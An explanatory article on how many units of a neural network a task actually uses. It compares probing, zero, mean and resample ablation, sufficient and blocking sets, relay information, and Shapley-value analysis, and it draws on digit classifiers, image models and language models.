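# How many of a neural network's units a task uses, and when a small subset is enough

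## What it means for a network to use a unit

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple elements, called neurons, that stand in layers between an input (the pixels of an image, or a stretch of text) and an output (a digit label, or a guess at the next word). A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed function. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, writes this for neuron $i$ of layer $\ell$ as

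$$y_{\ell i} = \sigma_{\ell i}\Big(\sum_j c_{ji}^{(\ell-1)}\, y_{(\ell-1)j} + b_{\ell i}\Big)$$

where the $c$ are the weights, $b$ is the bias and $\sigma$ is the activation function, most often $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max\{0,x\}$, which turns negative sums into zero. The resulting number, which varies with the input, is the neuron's activation. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. A designer fixes the width in advance, and training then adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are mostly right. Nothing in that procedure determines how many of the neurons a given task will end up using.

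Published measurements seem to disagree about whether a task uses many of a network's units or only a few. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) describes the information about a handwritten digit as "smeared" over all 20 hidden neurons of a typical small classifier. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained without regularization, a penalty that keeps weights small, still classified half of its digits correctly after losing the 40 highest-contributing neurons from a hidden layer of 200. With regularization, the same removal reduced accuracy to chance. By contrast, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, are enough to reproduce nearly all of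 its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject.

These results may not conflict. Hintze and Adami looked for information about the answer, Dixit and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on each neuron, and Arora and colleagues looked for a small set of neurons that can do the task while the others are held at a fixed average. The same network could give a large number on the first measurement and a small one on the last.

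### Which parts to count

A unit is whatever part of the network a researcher counts, usually a neuron. In image networks it can be a channel, which is all the outputs of one small filter that the network applies at every position in the image.

Language models offer more choices of unit. Most of them are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running sum, the residual stream, at each token position. Attention heads add information from other positions to that sum, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which contain the neurons, process each position separately and add their output. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several parallel MLP blocks, called experts, and a small routing network selects which of them process a given token. Mixtral 8x7B, which Dixit and colleagues also studied, has eight experts in each of its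 32 layers, or 256 in all.

The count depends heavily on the choice of unit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined models that each have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. The choice matters even within one MLP block. Arora and colleagues compared the activations of the hidden neurons with the block's outputs to the residual stream, and needed sets about 100 times smaller when they used the hidden neurons. They suspect this is because the activation function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which makes input features more likely to align with single neurons. They also count one neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so their figure of about 200 may represent fewer than 200 different neurons.

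In the weakest sense, a unit takes part in a task if its activation carries information about the answer. Researchers often test for this with a linear probe. They record activations on many inputs and fit a weighted sum of them to predict some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether later layers use it. Finding that out requires intervening in the network.

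### Three ways to switch a unit off

An ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input, to see what changes in the output. If $A(x)$ is the activation on input $x$, the three replacements, as defined by Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, are

$$A(x)\to 0, \qquad A(x)\to \mathbb{E}[A(X')], \qquad A(x)\to A(X')$$

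with $X'$ a random input from the same task. They go by the names of zero, mean and resample ablation.

Zero ablation treats zero as the absence of a signal. This is reasonable for a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on most inputs, but not for a unit whose activation is rarely near zero. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that such an unusual value can itself act as a strong signal to later parts of the network. Setting a unit to some other constant causes similar problems. Hintze and Adami give the example of a neuron that outputs 1.0 for every input. The neuron conveys nothing about the input, but forcing it to −1.0 may still change a lot, while forcing it to 1.0 changes nothing.

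*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, splits a head's output into its average and its variation around the average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Mean ablation is therefore a fair way to test what a unit conveys about the particular input, but a poor one when the constant part matters too. The average may also be a value that the unit never takes (a neuron that is always at −1 or +1 can average zero). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites Chan and colleagues for the view that zeros and averages both take the model too far from possible activations. Resample ablation avoids this by using the unit's activation on another input, but that activation carries information about the other input, which may clash with what the remaining units have computed.

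Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete what a unit conveyed about the input, and each may also "spoof" the later layers by inserting a misleading value. To estimate the effect of spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that increased error least. They tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences where it has to supply the right one of two names. For the median attention head or MLP block, the increase in error under the best constant was 11.1% of the increase under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. So most of the increase measured by the usual methods came from the inserted value. The number of components one has to keep also depends on the ablation, so a count is hard to interpret without knowing which ablation produced it. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large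 Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), for example, zero ablation required more components in the final submodel.

### Six neurons and two signals

Even if an ablation removed a unit's signal and did nothing else, the question "how many units does the task use?" would have several correct answers.

Suppose a hidden layer has six neurons. Neurons $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ hold identical copies of a signal A, and $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ hold identical copies of a signal B. The task succeeds if at least one copy of each signal survives. All six neurons carry information that a probe would detect. A unit is necessary if removing it alone breaks the task. None of these six is necessary, because removing any one of them leaves two copies of its signal.

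A sufficient set is a set of units that still does the task after we ablate every other unit in the layer or network under study. Here the smallest sufficient sets pair one $a$ with one $b$, so there are $3 \times 3 = 9$ of them. To break the task, we must remove all three copies of A or all three copies of B. If we keep two of the six neurons at random, 9 of the 15 possible choices are sufficient. If we keep three, 18 of the 20 are sufficient, and the other two fail because all three neurons carry the same signal. Any four neurons are sufficient, because removing two cannot remove all three copies of a signal.

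These numbers arise because the same task information is available from more than one set of units. A second layer of six neurons would lack this redundancy if each neuron held a different part of the answer and the output needed every part.

| | Three copies each of A and B | Six different parts |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that carry information | 6 | 6 |
| Necessary neurons | 0 | 6 |
| Size of the smallest sufficient set | 2 (nine such sets) | 6 (one such set) |
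| Smallest removal that breaks the task | 3 neurons | 1 neuron |
| Random choices of three that succeed | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Random choices of two that succeed | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The two layers are the same by the measure in the first row. They also have the same Shapley values. A unit's Shapley value is its marginal effect on performance, averaged over all orders in which the units could be added, and by symmetry it is one sixth for every neuron in both layers. Contributions can therefore be spread evenly both in a layer that can lose most of its neurons and in one that cannot lose any.

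Searches for a small set usually return only one, even when others exist. A greedy search goes through the neurons in some order and drops each one that the task can do without. In the first layer it always stops at two neurons, and the order determines which of the nine pairs it reports. The order can also determine the size of the set. Hintze and Adami describe a network of ten nodes in which three nodes together relay the information and two others relay the same information again. Once only these five remain in a search, each looks equally dispensable, and chance determines whether the search ends with the group of two or the group of three.

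Testing units one at a time does no better. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two such tests. Corrupting a single unit in an intact run identifies the units in an AND arrangement, where the output needs all of them. Restoring a single unit in a corrupted run identifies the units in an OR arrangement, where any one is enough. The layer with copies is an AND of two ORs, so neither test identifies any of its units. Corrupting $a_1$ leaves two copies of A, and restoring only $a_1$ leaves B missing.

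The two and the three in the table's first column are related. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) calls a set of units a blocking set if removing it leaves no sufficient set behind. The paper proves that the smallest sufficient set is also the smallest set with at least one unit from every blocking set, and that the smallest blocking set is also the smallest set with at least one unit from every sufficient set. In the example, the copies of A form one blocking set and the copies of B another, so a sufficient set needs a neuron from each. A blocking set needs a neuron from each of the nine sufficient pairs, so it must include all copies of A or all copies of B.

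The proof assumes that a sufficient set stays sufficient when units are added to it, which is not true of every network. Wurm gives an example with two hidden neurons that both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and an output that subtracts one from the other, so it is always zero. Deleting either neuron alone changes the output, so each is necessary, but deleting both leaves the output at zero, so the empty set is sufficient. For the same reason, a search that removes one unit at a time can stop before it finds the smallest sufficient set. Hadad and colleagues construct a six-node logical network in which such a search may stop at three nodes, even though one of them alone gives the right output and the other two cancel each other.

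The word "necessary" has a second use in this literature. Researchers who study circuits, which are sets of connected units they consider responsible for a behaviour, test whether a whole set is necessary. Li and Subramani call a circuit necessary if removing it degrades performance. By that standard the six neurons of the first layer are jointly necessary, although no single one is. The standard is also easy to meet, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) observes, because a full model is both necessary and sufficient for everything it does, without being minimal. A sufficient circuit doesn't have to be the smallest one either, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that circuit studies typically don't claim that it is.

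### Copies, parts and directions

Researchers tend to call a computation distributed when its contributions are spread over most of a layer's units. Both layers above fit this description, the first because it has many copies and the second because it has many indispensable parts. Removing spare copies shrinks the first layer without losing the behaviour, but switching the behaviour off requires disabling every copy. The second layer is harder to shrink and easier to switch off, because removing any one of the indispensable parts disrupts the behaviour.

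There is another way for a task to involve many neurons. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, divides the old idea of a distributed representation into composition, in which several independent features together describe an input, and superposition. Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons, each feature being a direction across several neurons. Three features can share two neurons, for instance, if they correspond to the activation pairs

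$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

which point 120 degrees apart. As long as only one feature is present at a time, a later layer can tell which. Set the second neuron to zero and $f_1$ is unharmed, but $f_2$ and $f_3$ both become $-\tfrac12$ on the remaining neuron and nothing can distinguish them any more. Set the first neuron to zero instead and $f_1$ disappears, while $f_2$ and $f_3$ stay distinct. Whether a neuron is necessary now depends on which features the task calls for, and the number of neurons involved is a poor guide to the number of features. There are no spare copies in this arrangement, and no neuron has a part of its own either.

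### Removing units and training fewer

All the counts so far are for a trained network from which an experimenter removes units without changing the remaining weights. Training a smaller network from the start is a different experiment, because every weight can change. It provides evidence about the minimum width, which is the fewest hidden units with which a task can be done. Even if a small set of units is enough inside a large trained network, training a network of that size from the start might still fail.

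Dropout is a training method that turns off a random subset of the hidden units at each step. Networks remain effective under it, which *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) takes as evidence of considerable redundancy. But these networks adapted to the removals during training, and a network trained without dropout may have less redundancy.

A smaller network can also compute the same function even when removing units from the larger one would not produce it. Wurm's example has one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The output subtracts the second from the first, which gives back $x$. Both neurons are necessary, because removing the first makes the output 0 for positive $x$ and removing the second makes it 0 for negative $x$. Yet a network with no hidden neurons can compute the same function by connecting the input directly to the output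 neuron, with weight 1 and no activation function. The larger network has no such connection, so removing neurons from it cannot produce the smaller one.

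## Units that carry information about the answer

A linear probe looks for information about the answer only in a weighted sum of activations, while information theory has a definition that covers any kind of dependence. It starts from the entropy of a variable $X$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

which measures in bits how uncertain the value of $X$ is. For ten equally common digits it is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. The mutual information of two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

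$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

A neuron that is active for the digits 0 to 4 and silent for 5 to 9 carries one bit about the digit.

Neurons can also carry information together that none of them carries alone. Suppose two neurons are each active on half the images of every digit, but they are both active or both inactive when the digit is even, and only one is active when it is odd. The pair then carries one bit about the digit, although neither neuron carries any information about it alone. Testing neurons one at a time would miss both, which is one reason to measure sets of neurons, as Hintze and Adami do.

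### Relay information

Hintze and Adami split a hidden layer into a set of nodes $Y_R$ (a node here is a neuron) and the remaining nodes $Y_0$. With $X_{in}$ for the correct label and $X_{out}$ for the network's answer, they define the relay information of the set as

$$I_R = H(X_{in};X_{out};Y_R\,|\,Y_0)$$

This measure is the information that the label, the answer and the set of nodes share, given the states of the remaining nodes. It conditions on those states because a node that neither reads the input nor affects the output might still copy the state of one that does.

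The paper does not simplify the definition further, but it can be written as a difference between two ordinary mutual informations:

$$I_R = I(X_{in};X_{out}\,|\,Y_0) - I(X_{in};X_{out}\,|\,Y_R,Y_0)$$

The exact activations of the whole hidden layer determine the network's answer, so once we know them the label can tell us nothing more about it. The second term is then zero, which leaves

$$I_R = I(X_{in};X_{out}\,|\,Y_0)$$

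The set $Y_R$ no longer appears on the right, so its score depends only on how much uncertainty about the answer the other nodes leave. The score is zero if they hold a full copy of the information. For example, the six-neuron layer has three copies each of signals A and B. If the answer is the pair of signals, worth one bit each, then the neurons $a_1$ and $b_1$ are a sufficient set, but their relay information is zero because the other four neurons reveal both signals. The three copies of A together score one bit. Relay information is therefore closer to a test of whether the network needs a set than of whether the set is enough.

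The measure would be useless on real data if it used exact activations. Nearly every image gives a neuron a slightly different activation, so in a finite dataset the activation of one neuron outside the set would usually be enough to identify the image, and almost every set smaller than the whole layer would score zero. Hintze and Adami therefore reduce each activation to one of two values, using a clustering algorithm to find the best cutoff for each neuron. Two images with different answers can then have the same pattern of values, so the second term may not be zero and the simple formula is only approximate. If the remaining neurons hold a full copy of the set's information in small differences between activations, reducing them to two values may lose that copy, and a set that should score zero can get a positive score.

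### Searching for the informative nodes

A layer of $N$ nodes has $2^N$ subsets, which is over a million for 20 nodes. Hintze and Adami therefore use a greedy search. It starts with every node in $Y_R$, tries moving each one to $Y_0$, and keeps the move that loses the least relay information. It repeats this with the remaining nodes until one is left. This takes $N(N+1)/2$ tests, or 210 for 20 nodes. On a desktop computer, the search took about 30 seconds, compared with about 24 hours for testing every subset. The search can give a wrong result when two sets hold the same information.

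The search also produces two scores for each node. If $\Delta I(i)$ is the information lost at the $i$-th removal, the importance of the $n$-th node removed is the running total

$$I_A(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta I(i)$$

The method adds up the losses because the last few nodes may hold information only jointly, like the pair whose matching values signal an even digit. Removing the first of these nodes loses all of that information, so without a running total the others would appear to contribute nothing. But the running total also gives identical nodes different scores if the search removes them at different times, and the scores add up to more than the layer's total information. Many high scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the network has that many separate sources of information.

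The other score is essentiality, the relay information lost by removing a node from the full layer. According to Hintze and Adami it vanishes for a redundant node, but their own formulas disagree about this. In an appendix they calculate the cost of removing the first of three nodes as $H(X_{out};Y_1|Y_2Y_3)$, which is the information that this node has and the others lack. Removing a copy then costs nothing. Relay information, however, conditions on the removed node. In a network that makes no errors, removing node $n$ from the full layer costs

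$$I(X_{in};X_{out}) - I(X_{in};X_{out}\,|\,Y_n) = I(X_{in};Y_n)$$

This is all the information the node carries about the digit by itself, including any that other nodes also carry. In the six-neuron layer, removing $a_1$ loses no information by the appendix's formula but one bit by the definition of relay information. Low essentiality therefore indicates redundancy only under the appendix's formula; under the definition of relay information, it means that the node carries little information on its own.

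### An ordinary network and a control

Hintze and Adami tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Their ordinary network had one hidden layer of 20 nodes with the activation function tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1, and they trained it to about 96% accuracy. For a control, they trained ten networks with two hidden nodes each, one network per digit, to distinguish that digit from the other nine. They then joined the ten into one network with 20 hidden nodes without further training, so they knew in advance which two nodes served each digit.

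They first compared the greedy search with a calculation over all subsets. Fewer than 0.9% of the subsets carried more information than the ones the search chose. That is a good result for a search that made 210 tests, but out of a million subsets, thousands could still be better.

In the control, the search found the right pair of nodes for each digit, apart from some noise, and these nodes were also highly essential. One other node seemed to relay information about the digit 1 but was not essential. The ordinary network had no such pairs. Its information about each digit was spread over many nodes in no apparent order, and any groups of nodes would overlap heavily. Many of the informative nodes were not essential, which Hintze and Adami take as a sign of redundancy.

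Their estimate of the layer's entropy supports that reading. Twenty two-valued nodes could form about a million patterns, but the estimated entropy was only 3.319 bits, equivalent to about ten equally common patterns. If the estimate is right, the state of most nodes can probably be predicted from the others. Four two-valued nodes can form 16 patterns, enough in principle to distinguish ten digits, so this layer had far more nodes than it needed merely to hold the answer. However, four of its actual nodes might not have been enough for the output layer to identify the digit.

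None of these measurements involves changing the network. To test whether the informative sets mattered, Hintze and Adami set the activations in those sets to zero and recorded the effect. In a regression that also included set size, relay information explained over 75% of the variance in this effect in the control and over 45% in the ordinary network, so the sets it picks out tend to matter. Hintze and Adami think the relation is weaker in the ordinary network because the information is spread over more nodes. Setting activations to zero may also weaken the relation, because a tanh node that is usually near −1 or 1 rarely outputs zero.

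### Where the claim of smearing comes from

Hintze and Adami describe the spread of information as typical of networks trained on MNIST. They also present it as further support for earlier findings that backpropagation, the standard training method, "smears" function over all nodes. Backpropagation calculates how the error depends on each weight and adjusts all the weights together. However, the first of the two papers they cite for these findings did not use backpropagation.

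*The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) compares three kinds of system that were evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. A genetic algorithm evolved them by copying the better performers in a population and mutating the copies at random. The systems, with ten hidden nodes each, were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which feed their hidden state back in at the next time step; LSTMs, a type of RNN with extra machinery for controlling what it stores; and Markov Brains, networks of logic gates whose wiring also evolves. Among the systems that reached perfect performance, information about a block's size, position and direction was most spread out in the RNNs and least spread out in the Markov Brains.

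Since evolution produced all three, the training method cannot explain the difference between them. The paper suggests that the wiring might, because nearly everything in an RNN or LSTM is connected to everything else. It also states that it did not test networks trained by deep learning. Its measure of smearing can't distinguish nodes that hold copies of the same information from nodes that hold different parts of it. For each fact and each pair of nodes, the measure adds the smaller of the two nodes' amounts of information about that fact. Two nodes that each carry half a bit about size therefore add half a bit, whether they hold the same half or different halves.

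The second paper cited, Kirkpatrick and Hintze (2019), is about the role of noise in the evolution of such representations. Kirkpatrick (2021) also studied smearing in systems evolved by a genetic algorithm, in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*.

Hintze and Adami (2022) later compared the two training methods directly in *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*. They trained 50 RNNs by each method, each with 16 recurrent nodes, until all of them classified simple block patterns perfectly. They then measured information transfer, which is how much the state of a set of nodes helps to predict the next state of another node, beyond what that node's own state predicts. Transfer per source node was greatest for sets of two under backpropagation and for sets of three under evolution, and it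 was higher in the evolved networks. "More focused" in the title refers to this higher transfer per node, even though the sets with the greatest transfer per node were slightly larger in the evolved networks. The result shows that the training method can affect how information moves, but it does not show that backpropagation spreads a task over every node. The amount transferred did not correlate, for any set size, with how much noise in the connecting weights harmed performance.

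Better evidence about backpropagation comes from Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*. They trained RNNs, LSTMs and a related design called GRUs, each with 12 recurrent nodes, to remember three binary facts and report them after a delay. Each condition had 20 networks, all with at least 98% accuracy. In all three designs, several nodes relayed each fact and many nodes relayed more than one, but setting nodes outside the relay sets to zero had little effect. In ordinary RNNs trained with a fixed delay, the information also moved from node to node between time steps, so the set of relay nodes depended on the time step at which it was measured.

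Backpropagation can concentrate information in a single unit. *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (2021) examined small RNNs trained by backpropagation on a logical task, with five networks at each of four levels of difficulty. It reports that in some of these networks, a single unit held a large amount of information that the other units lacked. It compares these units to "grandmother cells", hypothetical brain cells that each respond to one particular person or thing.

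The MNIST experiment is also a weak basis for a claim about typical networks because it used one dataset, one small layer, one optimiser and one loss function. Hintze and Adami expect the distribution of information to depend on the optimisation procedure. A layer of only 20 nodes may use all of them, where a layer of 2,000 would leave many unused. The control has a separate module for each digit by design, but nothing in ordinary training favours dividing the work that way. A node that detected a horizontal stroke at the top of the image would carry information about both 5 and 7, so it would look smeared in an analysis by digit even if it were dedicated to that stroke. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a small, fully connected layer trained on all ten digits need not form a separate module for each.

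### Information that the network does not use

A hidden neuron can carry information that the network cannot use. If its incoming weights are random and its outgoing weights are all zero, its activation varies with the image, so a probe can learn something about the digit from it, but the activation has no effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes such cases as "leftover" information from earlier processing.

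Information can be lost even at the very last step. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which the correct answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's scores for the two options are

$$S = (0,\ Z-2)$$

The second score is −2 when the answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so anyone who reads it can recover the answer every time. But the first score is always higher, so the model always outputs 0 and is right only half the time.

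In 2021 Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and observes how the model's behaviour changes. They found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task, according to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026).

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same gap in newer models that solve Sudoku, mazes and grid puzzles using two internal states. Linear probes could read many task variables from both states, but ablating the directions the probes found had about as much effect as the random controls. Replacing a whole state had a much larger effect. In the maze task, both states contained information about the path, but transplanting one of them from another run transferred that run's path more strongly than transplanting the other.

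In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, a probe on the full activations succeeds equally well at every layer. But *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that intervening along one direction at a single layer had by far the largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to that direction narrowed the search to layers 0 to 15 but could not single out layer 5. In part of a second model, BAGEL, only some layers had decodable information, and intervening along a single direction had no effect.

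Units can also affect the answer when probes recover little information about it from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied object counting in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process each patch as a token. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens that covered the objects could flip the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from those tokens. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the object tokens, but replacing their activations no longer changed the answer.

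These experiments intervened on layers, token positions and directions, so they did not measure what fraction of neurons carry unused information. Given the counting result, we cannot treat the number of units that pass a probe as an upper limit on the number the network uses. A probe can miss a unit the network uses if the information is in a form the probe cannot detect or appears only in combination with other units.

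## Units that contribute to the output

If we ablate units one at a time, a unit that has a copy appears to contribute nothing, as in the six-neuron layer with three copies of each signal. The Shapley value avoids this by measuring a unit's effect in combination with every possible set of other units. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s as a fair way to divide what a group earns among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ units, and let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the units in $S$ are intact. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is then

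$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of sets of the same size as $S$, so the formula averages first over the sets of each size and then over the $n$ possible sizes. A unit's effect when almost all other units are missing therefore counts as much as its effect when almost all of them are intact. Averaging over all orders of adding the units gives the same result.

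Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, give an example with three nodes. The network is right 10% of the time with none of them and 90% of the time with all three. Node 1 adds 45 percentage points when it comes first, 15 or 35 when it comes second (depending on which node is already there), and 5 when it comes last. Its average over the six orders is

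$$\phi_1 = \frac{45+45+15+35+5+5}{6} = 25$$

Removing only node 1 from the full layer would lower performance by just 5 points, because the other two nodes can mostly compensate for its loss. Shapley values always add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and the fully ablated one, which is 80 points here. Nodes 1 and 2 each get 25, so node 3 must get 30 (the paper prints 30.3).

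Interchangeable units get equal Shapley values. A unit that never changes performance gets a value of zero, and one that lowers performance on average gets a negative value.

### Estimating contributions from random removals

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires measuring performance for all $2^n$ sets of units, which is impossible for a large network. Multi-perturbation Shapley-value Analysis (MSA) estimates the values by sampling. It ablates the units one at a time in a random order, records how much performance changes when each unit is removed, and averages each unit's changes over many such orders. Removing units gives the same average as adding them, because the reverse of a random order is also a random order.

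The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, gave the neurons of a simulated agent the contribution values that best predicted its performance after several neurons were lost at once, partly to measure how localized or distributed a function is. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced Multi-perturbation Shapley value Analysis (MSA), which uses Shapley values instead. Neuroscientists still use MSA. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies it with 150 brain areas as the units.

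Single removals can miss important units even in a tiny network. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied 19 neurons that a genetic algorithm had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing only neuron 0 hardly affected the score, yet multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) ranked it as the highest contributor. Neuron 0 triggers the action of doing nothing. Another neuron excites it, and an inhibitory connection from neuron 0 to itself keeps it from overriding the other actions. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut only the inhibitory connection, the agent froze. Removing the whole neuron avoided this because it also removed the excitatory input. The neuron that supplies this input had a negative Shapley value, which single removals had not revealed.

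Sampling introduces noise, which can be large when there are many units. Suppose a task either succeeds or fails, and adding a unit never lowers performance. Performance then changes only once in each sampled order, so one unit gets all the credit for that order. With 256 equally important units and 1,000 orders, each unit gets about four credits on average, but by chance some will get one or none and others eight or more. The noise is smaller when performance is averaged over many test examples, because different examples fail at different points in the order.

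In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the method to large image classifiers. They studied Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, and ablated a filter by fixing its output at its average. To save time, they stopped removing filters in a given order once little accuracy remained, and they concentrated their sampling on filters near the cutoff for the top 100. The calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

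Ghorbani and Zou also removed Inception-v3's filters in random order, and the model stopped working after losing about 10% of them. A random tenth of the filters contains only about three of the 30 highest-scoring ones, so the loss of many low-scoring filters probably caused most of this damage. A few filters can therefore have very high contributions in a network that also needs thousands of others. Because a random 10% loss destroys performance, nearly all the effects that the Shapley values measure here come from networks with at least 90% of their filters intact.

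Ranking units by Shapley value doesn't necessarily identify the best set to keep, either. Adamczewski and colleagues scored how well rankings overlapped with the best sets of one to five nodes in two layers of a small image classifier, giving more weight to larger sets. In the layer of 10 nodes, ranking by single removals scored 0.70 and ranking by exact Shapley values scored 0.69. In the layer of 20 nodes, single removals scored 0.33, while Shapley values estimated from random orders scored 0.45. No fixed ranking could score above 0.60 in that layer. A ranking can't be perfect if, for example, node 5 is the best single node to remove but nodes 2 and 7 are the best pair.

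### An index of how evenly contributions are spread

Dixit and colleagues summarize a layer's Shapley values in a single number, the index of distributed computation. If $c_i$ is the contribution of neuron $i$, they square the contributions and divide by the total, so that the results add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}$$

They then take the entropy of these shares and divide it by the largest value it could have in a layer of $N$ neurons:

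$$D = \frac{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}{\log N}$$

The index is 1 if all neurons contribute equally and 0 if only one contributes. If $k$ neurons contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, it is

$$D = \frac{\log k}{\log N}$$

Fifty equal contributors therefore score 1.0 on the index in a layer of 50 neurons but about 0.74 in a layer of 200, because the larger layer also contains 150 idle neurons.

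An index of $D$ corresponds to $N^D$ neurons contributing equally. An index of 0.95 in a layer of 50 neurons corresponds to about 41, and an index of 0.80 in a layer of 200 corresponds to about 69. The index can therefore fall as a layer grows, even though more neurons contribute.

Squaring the contributions gives the largest ones much more weight. Suppose one neuron accounts for half of a layer's performance and 50 others account for the other half, at 1% each. After squaring, the first neuron makes up 98% of the total, so the index is about 0.04, close to the score for a layer with a single contributor. Without squaring, the index would be about 0.67.

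Squaring also removes the sign, so a neuron that reduces accuracy raises the index as much as one that improves it by the same amount. This matters for unregularized networks, where Dixit and colleagues found neurons that helped with some digits and harmed others.

### Regularization in a digit classifier

Dixit and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST with one hidden layer of between 5 and 200 neurons. Some networks had L1 regularization, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the quantity that training minimizes. Others had L2 regularization, which adds the squares of the weights, and the rest had neither. They trained each configuration ten times, and accuracy was above 90% in every configuration. They ablated neurons by setting their activations to zero.

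When Dixit and colleagues removed the 40 neurons that contributed most, out of 200, only the unregularized networks kept any useful accuracy, about 50%. Removing the 160 that contributed least did not harm the regularized networks and only slightly lowered the accuracy of the unregularized ones.

The two removals test the layer's top 40 neurons and bottom 160 separately. The top 40, a fifth of the layer, are enough by themselves with regularization and nearly enough without it. Regularization makes a larger difference to the bottom 160, which alone can do almost nothing in the regularized networks but still classify about half the digits in the unregularized ones. In the unregularized networks, contributions are more evenly spread, and the rest of the layer can therefore also do much of what the top 40 do.

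The form of the two penalties helps explain the concentration. L1 regularization pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so weights that do little to reduce error tend to disappear. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero contributes nothing to the output. The pull of L2 weakens as a weight shrinks, which fits the finding that removing the top 40 did more damage under L1. L2 can also favour using more neurons, because splitting one large weight between two copies of a neuron reduces the sum of squares.

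In layers of 100 neurons, L1 produced a few hubs, neurons that contributed heavily to several digits at once. Regularization also made high contributors easier to recognize from their weights. Under L1, the average size of a neuron's weights correlated strongly with its Shapley value at every width. Without regularization, there was almost no correlation in layers of up to about 50 neurons, roughly the width Dixit and colleagues consider just sufficient for the task. Removing the neurons with the smallest weights would therefore be a poor way to remove the unimportant ones from such a layer.

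Other kinds of regularization may have the opposite effect. Ghorbani and Zou trained two versions of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 2,976 filters, to tell men's faces from women's, one with dropout on its filters and one without. The dropout version was slightly less accurate (95% against 98%) but less sensitive to losing its highest contributors, and it could lose almost half of its filters if they were the lowest contributors. Removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance. Whether regularization concentrates contributions therefore depends on the kind, and probably on its strength, which Dixit and colleagues do not report for L1 and L2.

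The index fell as layers grew wider in all three conditions, but it fell least without regularization. The conditions can be compared at any one width because $\log N$ is the same for all of them. Dixit and colleagues interpret the fall with width as a more limited use of the available neurons. This is true of the proportion used, but the number of neurons contributing could have stayed the same or increased.

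They also calculated the index separately for each digit. It was highest for 9 and lowest for 1, which they attributed to the more complex shape of the 9. The network also used similar neurons for digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9.

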